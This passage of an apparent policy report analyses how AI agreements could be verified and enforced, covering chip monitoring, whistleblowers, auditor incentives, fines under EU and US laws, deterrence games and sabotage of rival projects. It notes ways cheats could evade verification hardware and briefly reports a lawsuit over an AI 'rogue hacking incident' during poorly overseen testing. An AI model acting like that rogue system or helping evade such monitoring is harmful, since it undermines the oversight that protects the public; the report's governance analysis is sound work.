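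| Outside evaluators | What a company's models can do and how it develops them | Models and projects the company hides |
| National intelligence | Undeclared projects, without the rival's permission | Projects with very good security |
| Whistleblowers | Deception, and research that leaves few physical traces | Projects with few, loyal or closely watched staff |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides similar methods into six layers. Three rely on hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think that states could set up the staff-based layers with relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the hardware until researchers solve several open problems.

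Security features inside each chip could record its work, while devices outside could intercept the data that chips exchange or measure their power use. Inspectors could then re-run a sample of the declared work to check that it was genuine, and check that all the declared work accounted for the computing power the site had used. Outside measurements are imprecise, so a small undeclared project could go unnoticed. Reducing the error might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean installing millions.

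Aarne and Petrie describe a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, would report what the chip had done in a way others could verify, and could also block work that broke agreed rules. Rival states would have to trust a device that one of them might have designed to deceive the other. One solution is for each side to supply its own processor, and for the device to lock if the two processors disagree.

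Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the devices during manufacture. If they took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. This protects fairly well against a secret training run, which needs many chips. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it.

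Hardware checks also reveal little about what a model can do. Outside evaluators can test that directly, but they need access inside the company because secret models used only internally are harder to monitor than released ones, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged such access in September 2026. This access wouldn't help evaluators detect a project in a building they don't know about.

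Finding those projects is mostly a job for intelligence agencies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, intercept communications, and run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. Baker and colleagues add that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to prove what it knows. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a disclosure dilemma, in which publishing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect. If an agency keeps its evidence secret, other governments have to take its word.

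### How the chance of a leak grows

If each of *n* people who know about a violation has the same chance *r* of revealing it, and each acts independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

The table applies this to the numbers of contributors that Baker and colleagues counted for two AI models, with invented values of *r*.

| People who know | Chance of a leak if *r* is 1% | Chance of a leak if *r* is 0.1% |
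|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 85 (GPT-4, core contributors) | 57% | 8% |
| 287 (GPT-4, all listed contributors) | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 (Gemini, all listed contributors) | Over 99.9% | 71% |

In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery was enough to deter a breakout. If each person who knew the secret had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it within the response window, 39 people would have to know it to reach that level, or 383 people if the chance were 0.1 per cent.

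The assumption that people leak independently is a strong one, because the same security service may be watching all of them. Suppose its surveillance is equally likely to be perfect, so that nobody leaks, or lax, so that each person has a 2 per cent chance of leaking. The average risk per person is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak among 287 people falls from 94 to 50 per cent, and adding more people can't raise it above 50 per cent.

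Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might use only a small, carefully vetted group, and that AI could reduce the number of staff a project needs. They suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that work as engineers to report violations too, although a violator could remove this behaviour.

Planners can do more to raise *r*. Baker and colleagues recommend letting staff confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, since an engineer can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. They also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that meeting an inspector doesn't mark anyone as an informer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds guarantees of asylum for whistleblowers. These matter most in a country that would imprison the whistleblower, though they may not help someone whose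 family can't leave.

Independence also matters when combining methods. Suppose six independent methods each catch half of all violations and each wrongly flag 2 per cent of honest parties. If one alarm triggers a response, together they catch 98 per cent of violations but also flag 11 per cent of honest parties. If the response requires two alarms, they catch 89 per cent and wrongly flag only 0.6 per cent. However, real methods can fail together. Chip sensors, inspectors and evaluators would all miss a hidden data centre because none of them is there. A planner should therefore check that at least two methods cover each of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks, instead of counting methods overall.

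### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation for why states don't simply accept as much monitoring as they need to make an agreement safe. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 40 per cent chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 30 per cent chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. Then no level of inspection works, even if both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

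Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat. That result assumes that monitoring costs very little. In Gan's game, the cost of monitoring could by itself make an agreement unworkable.

A planner should be careful about treating a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it thoroughly would have exposed how he was guarded while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

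The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because spies could easily see ships being built. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where inspections would have been necessary. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worse when the restricted activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work, or close to other secrets. AI development fits most of this description. A prohibited training run can look much like a permitted one, and the same building may hold valuable models and government data. But private companies own many of the sites, so inspections should be less threatening there than at military bases.

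The conflict may not explain every failure to reach a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. A state that would rather race can use the danger of inspections as an excuse to refuse a deal. Offering a less revealing form of inspection is a good way to find out whether the state's objection is sincere.

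### Showing compliance without showing everything

The United States and the Soviet Union solved a version of this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether each missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

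For AI, the equivalent would be a check that reports only whether declared work followed the rules. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides physically guard. Inspectors would re-run samples of a developer's work there, without taking away its models, data or code. How much inspectors must learn also depends on how the rule is worded. They can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about its models, but they would have to learn a lot about a model to confirm that a training run didn't improve its capabilities.

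A neutral monitor could also see everything and report only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies, which may be difficult after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better remote sensing avoids this problem because the monitored state doesn't have to let anyone in. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible. Satellites could do the same for an AI agreement that covered only very large data centres.

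An opinion article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China needn't wait for new technology to detect violations. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, code and records of computing use. The article says these inspections would reveal little more than rivals can already steal.

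That may be true of trade secrets, but the article doesn't adequately address the danger of attack. It suggests that if one country refused inspections, the other could slow it down by corrupting its training data or sabotaging its chips. Inspectors inside a company would learn how to do that. The proposal is most plausible as an emergency measure, when both governments fear uncontrolled AI more than each other. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, which could give the two governments less risky options in such an emergency.

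### Giving auditors a reason to look

Even an auditor with full access may not look very hard, because thorough testing is expensive and a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Bova et al. (2024) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each violation they find can fail to solve this problem.

In the model, 50 auditors check 50 AI companies. A thorough auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies and earns 1 unit less than a careless one, which catches none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to be safe. When the danger is in the range where auditing matters, companies with thorough auditors choose to be safe and the rest don't. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, so it has to base payments on results. With a payment of 1.2, the auditors earn the following.

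| Payment rule | Thorough auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pay only for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Pay every auditor, but take the money back for missing unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

A thorough auditor earns no bounty because its thoroughness has already made the company comply. Only the last rule, which Bova et al. call Vigilant Incentives, makes thoroughness worthwhile for the auditor, as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 here.

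Bova et al. then simulate what happens when auditors and companies learn by copying more successful peers. Under the bounty, careless auditing takes over and companies stay unsafe. Under Vigilant Incentives, many auditors become thorough, but some grow complacent once companies behave well, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

The rule depends on the government discovering what careless auditors miss, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovered only a fraction *d* of the misses, a careless auditor would keep the payment the rest of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 1/*d* to make thoroughness worthwhile. A payment of 1.2 would work only if the government discovered more than 83 per cent of misses. If it discovered 25 per cent, the payment would have to exceed 4. So a government that hires auditors still has to monitor AI companies itself.

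The benefits are also weaker when the model has 10 AI companies instead of 50, and fewer than 10 companies are at the frontier. Larger payments can encourage auditors to slow down companies whose work isn't dangerous enough to justify the delay. Auditors may also refuse to take part if one missed violation could ruin them. The model supports paying auditors for deterring violations as well as for finding them, but a government can't use it to decide how much to pay.

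Rewards for whistleblowers are also bounties, but the same objection mostly doesn't apply to them. An engineer who already knows about a violation doesn't need to invest in finding it, so a few years of good behavior by companies won't make whistleblowers disappear. Bova et al. also warn that bounties tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. Rewards could tempt whistleblowers to do the same, so they should depend on inspectors confirming the report.

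## Making violations cost more than they gain

Detecting a violation changes a developer's behaviour only if something costly follows. Leaving aside mistaken penalties and the cost of hiding a violation, the compliance condition reduces to Becker's rule that a penalty deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *F* is the penalty, *p* is the chance that the violator pays it and *G* now covers the whole gain, including what the violator saves by ignoring the rules. If a developer would gain €100 million and has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine must exceed €400 million. Taking away only the gain isn't enough unless the developer is certain to be caught.

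The chance that a violator pays a penalty, *p*, is lower than the chance of detection, because a regulator must notice the violation, prove it, decide to act and then win in court. If each of the four steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time, *p* is 24 per cent.

Becker's rule also works only if the violator can pay. A company can't pay more than it owns, so fines are a weak deterrent against violations that could do far more damage than the company is worth. The risk of punishing honest developers by mistake also limits how large fines should be.

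### What current AI laws threaten

| Law | Largest penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
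| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |

The EU can impose by far the largest fines. They are capped at €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

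The same cap on fines applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model. This is sensible, because a provider with something serious to hide would refuse and pay if the fine for refusing were much smaller. But the equal cap prevents this only if the Commission is willing to fine a refusal as heavily as the violation it might conceal.

The American penalties are tiny by comparison. At the third-quarter rate reported earlier, Anthropic takes in about $7.6 million an hour, or $1 million every eight minutes. California's penalty covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because the developer writes that framework, it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It must publish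 any major change with a justification, so the public would at least see that it had weakened its promises.

New York punishes much the same failures (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). But a developer that refuses the audit risks a penalty of only $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

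Legislators in California and New York considered larger penalties than they enacted. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

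The state laws may still influence developers in ways other than fines. They are mainly transparency laws, and a company proven to have violated one could lose customers, insurance cover or the trust of its staff. A planner who relies on those effects should estimate them separately, because the fines will deter very little.

### When would breaking the EU rules pay?

Suppose a developer could release a model early by skipping an evaluation that the AI Act requires. The 3 per cent cap is real, but the rest of this example is assumed:

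- The developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year was €10 billion, so the largest possible fine is €300 million.
- It has grown quickly and now takes in €4 billion a month.
- Each month of early release adds 5 per cent to its revenue, or €200 million, and half of that is profit.
- If the Commission catches the developer, it imposes one fine at the maximum.
- The violation has no other cost, such as lost customers or lawsuits.

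The gain is therefore €100 million for each month of early release.

| Chance of being caught and fined | Expected fine | Breaking the rule pays if the release is earlier by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €30 million | 9 days |
| 25% | €75 million | 23 days |
| 50% | €150 million | 45 days |
| 100% | €300 million | 90 days |

Even certain punishment wouldn't deter a developer that could gain four months by breaking the rules. If the chance of punishment were 25 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €800 million, or 8 per cent of the preceding year's turnover, to deter a violation that gained two months.

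The least certain figure is the monthly gain. If early release were worth €25 million a month, every period in the table would be four times as long. The choice of year matters as much. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the violation or the one before the fine. If turnover in the relevant year were €40 billion, the cap would rise to €1.2 billion and the periods would also be four times as long. For a company growing this fast, a fine based on an earlier year's sales is far less than what it can gain today.

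American penalties would barely deter early release. If releasing early were worth $100 million a month, a $1 million fine, even if certain to be imposed, would offset only about seven hours of that gain.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has begun by formally requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By early December, there were no public reports of a fine on a model provider, so it was still unclear how close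 to the maximum the Commission would set its fines.

California has moved faster, but it has relied on older law. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information about cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. On November 16, the state sued over the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, which don't rest on SB 53. That law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage, so it may fit the attack poorly.

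Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 per violation. The attorney general has spoken of 80 known incidents. If the court counted each as one violation, the total would be $200,000.

Two of the state's other demands matter more. It wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Making OpenAI give up profits targets the gain directly, but by Becker's rule it deters too little when some violators escape. The profit from an unsafe test of an unreleased model may also be hard to calculate.

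OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The attorney general says the company has lacked transparency. Whoever is right, a developer that expects disclosure to bring a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less. A law can weaken that reason by punishing concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones.

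### Losing the market or a licence

A regulator can also ask a company to stop selling its model. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined under Article 101, so its incentive to comply depends on the size of the fine and how much it wants to stay on good terms with the EU.

Suppose the developer in the example earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and half of that revenue is profit. Losing the EU market for six months would cost it €2.4 billion, eight times the largest fine. With a 10 per cent chance of that loss, breaking the rule would pay only if the release came more than 72 days early, compared with 9 days if the penalty were the fine. The loss also grows with current sales, so the deterrent doesn't weaken if the developer grows quickly.

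A complete ban would also cut off Europe's hospitals, banks and software firms from the service, so a developer may reasonably doubt that the Commission would go through with it. If the Commission were eight times as likely to impose the fine as the ban, the two would deter equally. Recalling only the model that the developer released early would be more believable, because customers could go back to the one they were using a few weeks before. The recall would also end the gain from the violation.

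Without a licensing requirement, a developer can sell its model while the regulator builds a case. If the law required a licence before release, the developer would have to wait until it had satisfied the regulator, so delay would hurt the developer. This would give the regulator more power over honest developers as well as dishonest ones, and make its mistakes more harmful. A licence to sell or a market ban would not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally unless the rules also covered internal use.

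### Strict penalties behind a weak standard

Even when penalties make everyone meet a safety standard, the standard can make AI less safe if it is too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as health care. Each can pay to improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both and strictly penalizes violations.

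In their basic example, the two firms split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding an amount *x* of safety costs *x*². Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the comparison. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, because beyond that point its extra cost exceeds its half of the extra revenue. The formulas give the results below, which count only revenue and costs from safety.

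| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.5 and specialist's product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

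In this example, setting a minimum of 0.4 for the specialist lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it stops paying for safety, and the specialist does only what the law requires. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety in the same way.

Strong rules for both firms leave both better off. Each would gain if both contributed 0.5, but the specialist moves last and would rather contribute only 0.25. The developer expects this, so a private promise wouldn't work. The rules give each firm a reason to trust the other's contribution.

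Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire in every game with quadratic costs where, without regulation, both firms would invest in both safety and performance. It doesn't backfire when it applies only to the developer. The American state laws in the table apply to frontier developers, so this result gives little reason to expect them to backfire. The concern applies more to proposals that would leave developers alone and set modest standards for those who use their models.

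In the model, safety is a single quantity that customers pay for, and there is only one developer and one specialist. Competition could change the result, because a specialist that could choose among several developers might refuse to buy from one that left all the safety work to the specialist.

### Punishment without a court

The main deterrent to violations between the United States and China is the loss of future cooperation, as in Telser's self-enforcing agreements. It is easy to derive how much the parties must care about the future for this deterrent to work.

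Suppose two developers choose in each round whether to comply or race. Each complies until the other races, and then races forever. As before, *a* is the payoff when both comply, *c* is the payoff from racing alone and *d* is the payoff when both race. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. δ is lower if a developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

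Complying forever is worth

*a* + *a*δ + *a*δ² + … = *a*/(1 − δ).

Racing now brings *c* once and *d* in every later round, which is worth

*c* + *d*δ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *d*).

In the first prisoner's dilemma between A and B, *a* = 3, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, so δ must be at least one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same values for *a* and *c* but set *d* at 2, which raises the threshold to one-half because a race is then a milder punishment.

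Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If a developer can race alone for *k* rounds before its rival responds, δ^*k* must meet the threshold. For A and B, with monthly rounds and a δ of 0.95, the agreement can hold even if the rival takes up to 21 months to respond.

Racing forever is a harsh response to what might be a false alarm. The developers could instead race for one round and then return to the agreement. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the next, so this shorter punishment deters cheating if δ is at least one-half. It requires developers to be more patient than permanent racing does, but a mistake does less damage.

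Any threat of punishment must be credible. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor can credibly threaten to race if its rival does, because complying alone would leave it worse off. But both sides would do better still if they resumed complying immediately, and a violator that expects this has little to fear. A fixed period of punishment, announced in advance, may be more credible than an endless one.

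### Why a decisive win breaks the bargain

Repeated play relies on the injured party being able to hit back. Suppose that a round of racing alone might end the contest for good, giving the winner a payoff of *v* in every later round. Let *w* be the chance of this. If the attempt fails, both developers race from then on and get 1 each per round. With A's and B's other payoffs unchanged, complying is worthwhile only if

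δ × [3 − *w*(*v* − 1)] ≥ 1.

| Chance that racing alone is decisive (*w*) | Lowest δ that works if the winner gets 4 a round | Lowest δ that works if the winner gets 10 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.48 | None |
| 70% | None | None |

With a prize of 10 a round, a chance of victory above 22 per cent makes cooperation impossible, however much the developers care about the future, because a patient developer fears a long punishment more but also values a permanent victory more. A threat meant to deter an attempt at permanent victory has to take effect before the attempt succeeds.

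### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states have a threat of this kind because they can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before the project is finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, the threat is to make the bid fail rather than to punish it afterward, as in nuclear deterrence.

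States would spy on one another's AI projects. A state that saw a threatening one could begin with cyberattacks or by disrupting the supply of chips. If those failed, it could bomb data centres and the power plants that serve them, or even attack targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a rough version of this to emerge without any treaty, because no major power would let a rival prepare to dominate it without responding. They want governments to stabilize it by explaining in advance how they would escalate, and by keeping AI projects open to monitoring and sabotage.

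A simple inequality shows what the threat depends on. Sabotage is worth carrying out if

*u* × *s* × *L* > *E*,

where *u* is the chance that the project really is a bid for dominance, *s* is how far sabotage would lower its chance of success, *L* is the loss from being dominated and *E* is the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Take invented values of 100 for *L* and 0.4 for *s*, and suppose sabotage carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that would cost 300, so that *E* is 30. A state that was certain about the project would act, since 40 exceeds 30. If it put *u* at 70 per cent, it would hold back, and a rival that knew this could go ahead.

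Critics doubt that a state could be sure a rival was making a bid for AI dominance in time to respond. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance may look like ordinary research until late on. Better algorithms can raise a model's capability without new buildings that satellites could photograph, and AI that does its own research could shorten the warning time. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the treaty that banned it, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors.

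Defenders can reply that the largest AI projects still need huge data centres and many employees, and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from foreign spies. They can add that a government unsure where the line is may stay well away from it. That helps if the government is cautious, but one that underestimates its rival's fear could cross the line by accident.

Sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent, especially if a state bombs targets inside a nuclear-armed rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI. They think it is particularly plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A state that expects its rival's data centres to be better protected next year also has a reason to strike now.

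The reply is that a state can begin with quiet, limited sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and that rivals who have agreed on the steps in advance are less likely to misread them. It is also somewhat plausible that a state facing permanent domination might go to war whether or not anyone had planned for it. If limited sabotage carries a 5 per cent risk of war, *E* in the inequality halves to 15, and the state would act if *u* were above 37.5 per cent. But limited sabotage may also do less, which lowers *s*.

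The threat of sabotage may not be credible. A developer can copy a model to several sites, bury its data centres or rebuild after an attack, so sabotage may only delay the project. If *s* in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.25, even a state that was certain about the project would do better not to act. Leaders who don't believe AI could bring dominance would put *L* much lower and would be unlikely to risk a war to stop the project.

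Defenders can answer that delay is often enough, since a state can sabotage the same project again, and that the bidder will give up once it expects each attempt to fail. States could also keep the threat strong by agreeing not to shield their data centres, or by sharing an off-switch. But such an arrangement must satisfy the participation condition, and a leader that expects to win has little reason to leave its own projects exposed. A state that secretly protects its projects would also gain the advantage that the arrangement was meant to prevent.

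MAIM seems most credible as a deterrent against a large, visible project that its rivals agree is a bid for dominance. It offers much less protection against carelessness. Two states could each avoid provoking an attack while their companies cut corners on safety, and neither would have a reason to sabotage the other until an accident happened.

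## Making compliance cheaper and more rewarding

A penalty for breaking an agreement's rules can't give a developer a reason to join if joining would leave it worse off. If following the rules costs more than membership is worth (*K* is above *V*), honest members lose out even when the fine is zero. For such a developer to gain by joining, *K* has to fall or *V* has to rise.

As before, lowering *K* helps with both joining and complying, while raising *V* helps with complying only if violators lose the benefit.

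| Instrument | Main effect | When it also encourages compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes safety cheaper | Lowers *K* | Always |
| Tax credit for safety work | Lowers *K* | If cheats can't claim it |
| Public procurement | Raises *V* | If violators lose their contracts |
| Liability for harm | Makes unsafe work less profitable, inside or outside the agreement | If the developer could pay the damages |
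| Insurance | Lowers premiums for safer developers | If insurers can tell who is safe |
| Shared technology | Raises *V* | If the sharing stops after a violation |
| Side payment to a leader | Raises *V* | If the leader gets it in instalments |

### What safety costs a developer

Safety research uses chips that could be serving customers or developing better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. The model covers the 18 months between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

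A company that diverts computing power to safety from serving customers loses revenue but keeps pace with its competitors, whereas diverting it from capability research makes the company fall behind. Under the same assumptions, halving the research share would delay the end of the period by about four months. A government can compensate a company for lost revenue but can't easily restore a lost lead. Subsidies should therefore work best when the computing power for safety comes from serving customers.

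In Gan's scenario, customers giving up about two months' worth of service can allow enough safety research to cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts lower. These risks are assumptions, so the results are only illustrative. Gan also finds that customers can lose less if the computing power comes from capability research instead. Developers may therefore most resist the option that takes the least from customers.

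Anthropic has accepted some of this loss. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. How much it loses depends on how long it waits and what its rivals do in the meantime.

### Catalytic regulation

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes that the US government reward safety while there is little political support for requiring it. Companies would get tax credits for safety research, and customers would get a credit of perhaps 10 per cent of the price for using certified systems. Companies that led on safety would get priority in federal procurement and faster security clearances. A presidential medal would go to about three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools.

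Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. These companies already had plenty of money, but the credit led them to spend more of it on rare diseases. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, noting that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and gave it only 1 to 2 per cent.

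The political argument for rewards is that American officials see AI mainly as a race with China, and that the industry fights even light rules. Tax credits and procurement don't slow development or require senators to defend restrictions on American companies. Arbel expects the case for rewards to get stronger as the race intensifies. Rewards could also help establish later rules, because the practices they spread could become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases.

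This is a good argument that rewards would meet less resistance than mandates, but Congress would still have to fund them. If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion qualified for a 10 per cent credit, crediting that one company's customers would cost $840 million a quarter. The threat of losing the credit would deter violations much better than a $1 million state fine, but $840 million a quarter is hard to reconcile with Arbel's description of the measures as low-cost.

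Companies could also claim credits for work that mainly improves capability, since many safety benchmarks track general ability. Arbel considers this the most serious objection and proposes audits. He also argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, because companies already have every incentive to invest in capability. But a company could divert the subsidy just by relabeling work it already planned to do, and the government would get no extra safety for its money.

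Rewards that don't slow anyone down also have a limited effect on a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Making all of them put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent, while a shared limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The safety requirement lowers the risk much less because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

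Procurement can also work against safety, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A planner who uses government contracts to reward safe conduct needs some assurance that the next administration will want the same conduct.

### Liability and insurance

Liability corrects for the risks that developers impose on other people by making them pay for the harm they cause. But according to an article from the Institute for Law & AI, it does not solve the public-good problem in safety research. A company that pays for a discovery still can't capture all of the discovery's value to others.

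Like fines, liability deters weakly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $900 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can expect to lose only $9 billion, so it would refuse to spend $10 billion to remove the danger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages. These could help if courts imposed them after smaller accidents that a company could survive, but they would not help if courts imposed them only after the catastrophe.

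Compulsory insurance could help close the gap, because an insurer charges before the harm occurs. But insurance can make a company less careful. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and cuts expected damages from 5 to 2. An uninsured company that could pay the damages would take the precaution, but a fully insured one would do so only if the insurer lowered its premium by more than 1. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution and adjust the premium for it.

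Insurers can price some AI risks. Munich Re covers the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base their terms on simulated tests of how often a system makes mistakes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think such tests could partly replace the missing record of past claims. They expect cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers coordinate.

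None of this shows that insurers can price a catastrophe. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability: the largest possible loss is too big, insurers lack a reliable estimate of how often losses will occur, and they can't see how their customers use and control AI. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in insurers' filings for general liability policies by mid-2026. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise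 to cover a catastrophic incident.

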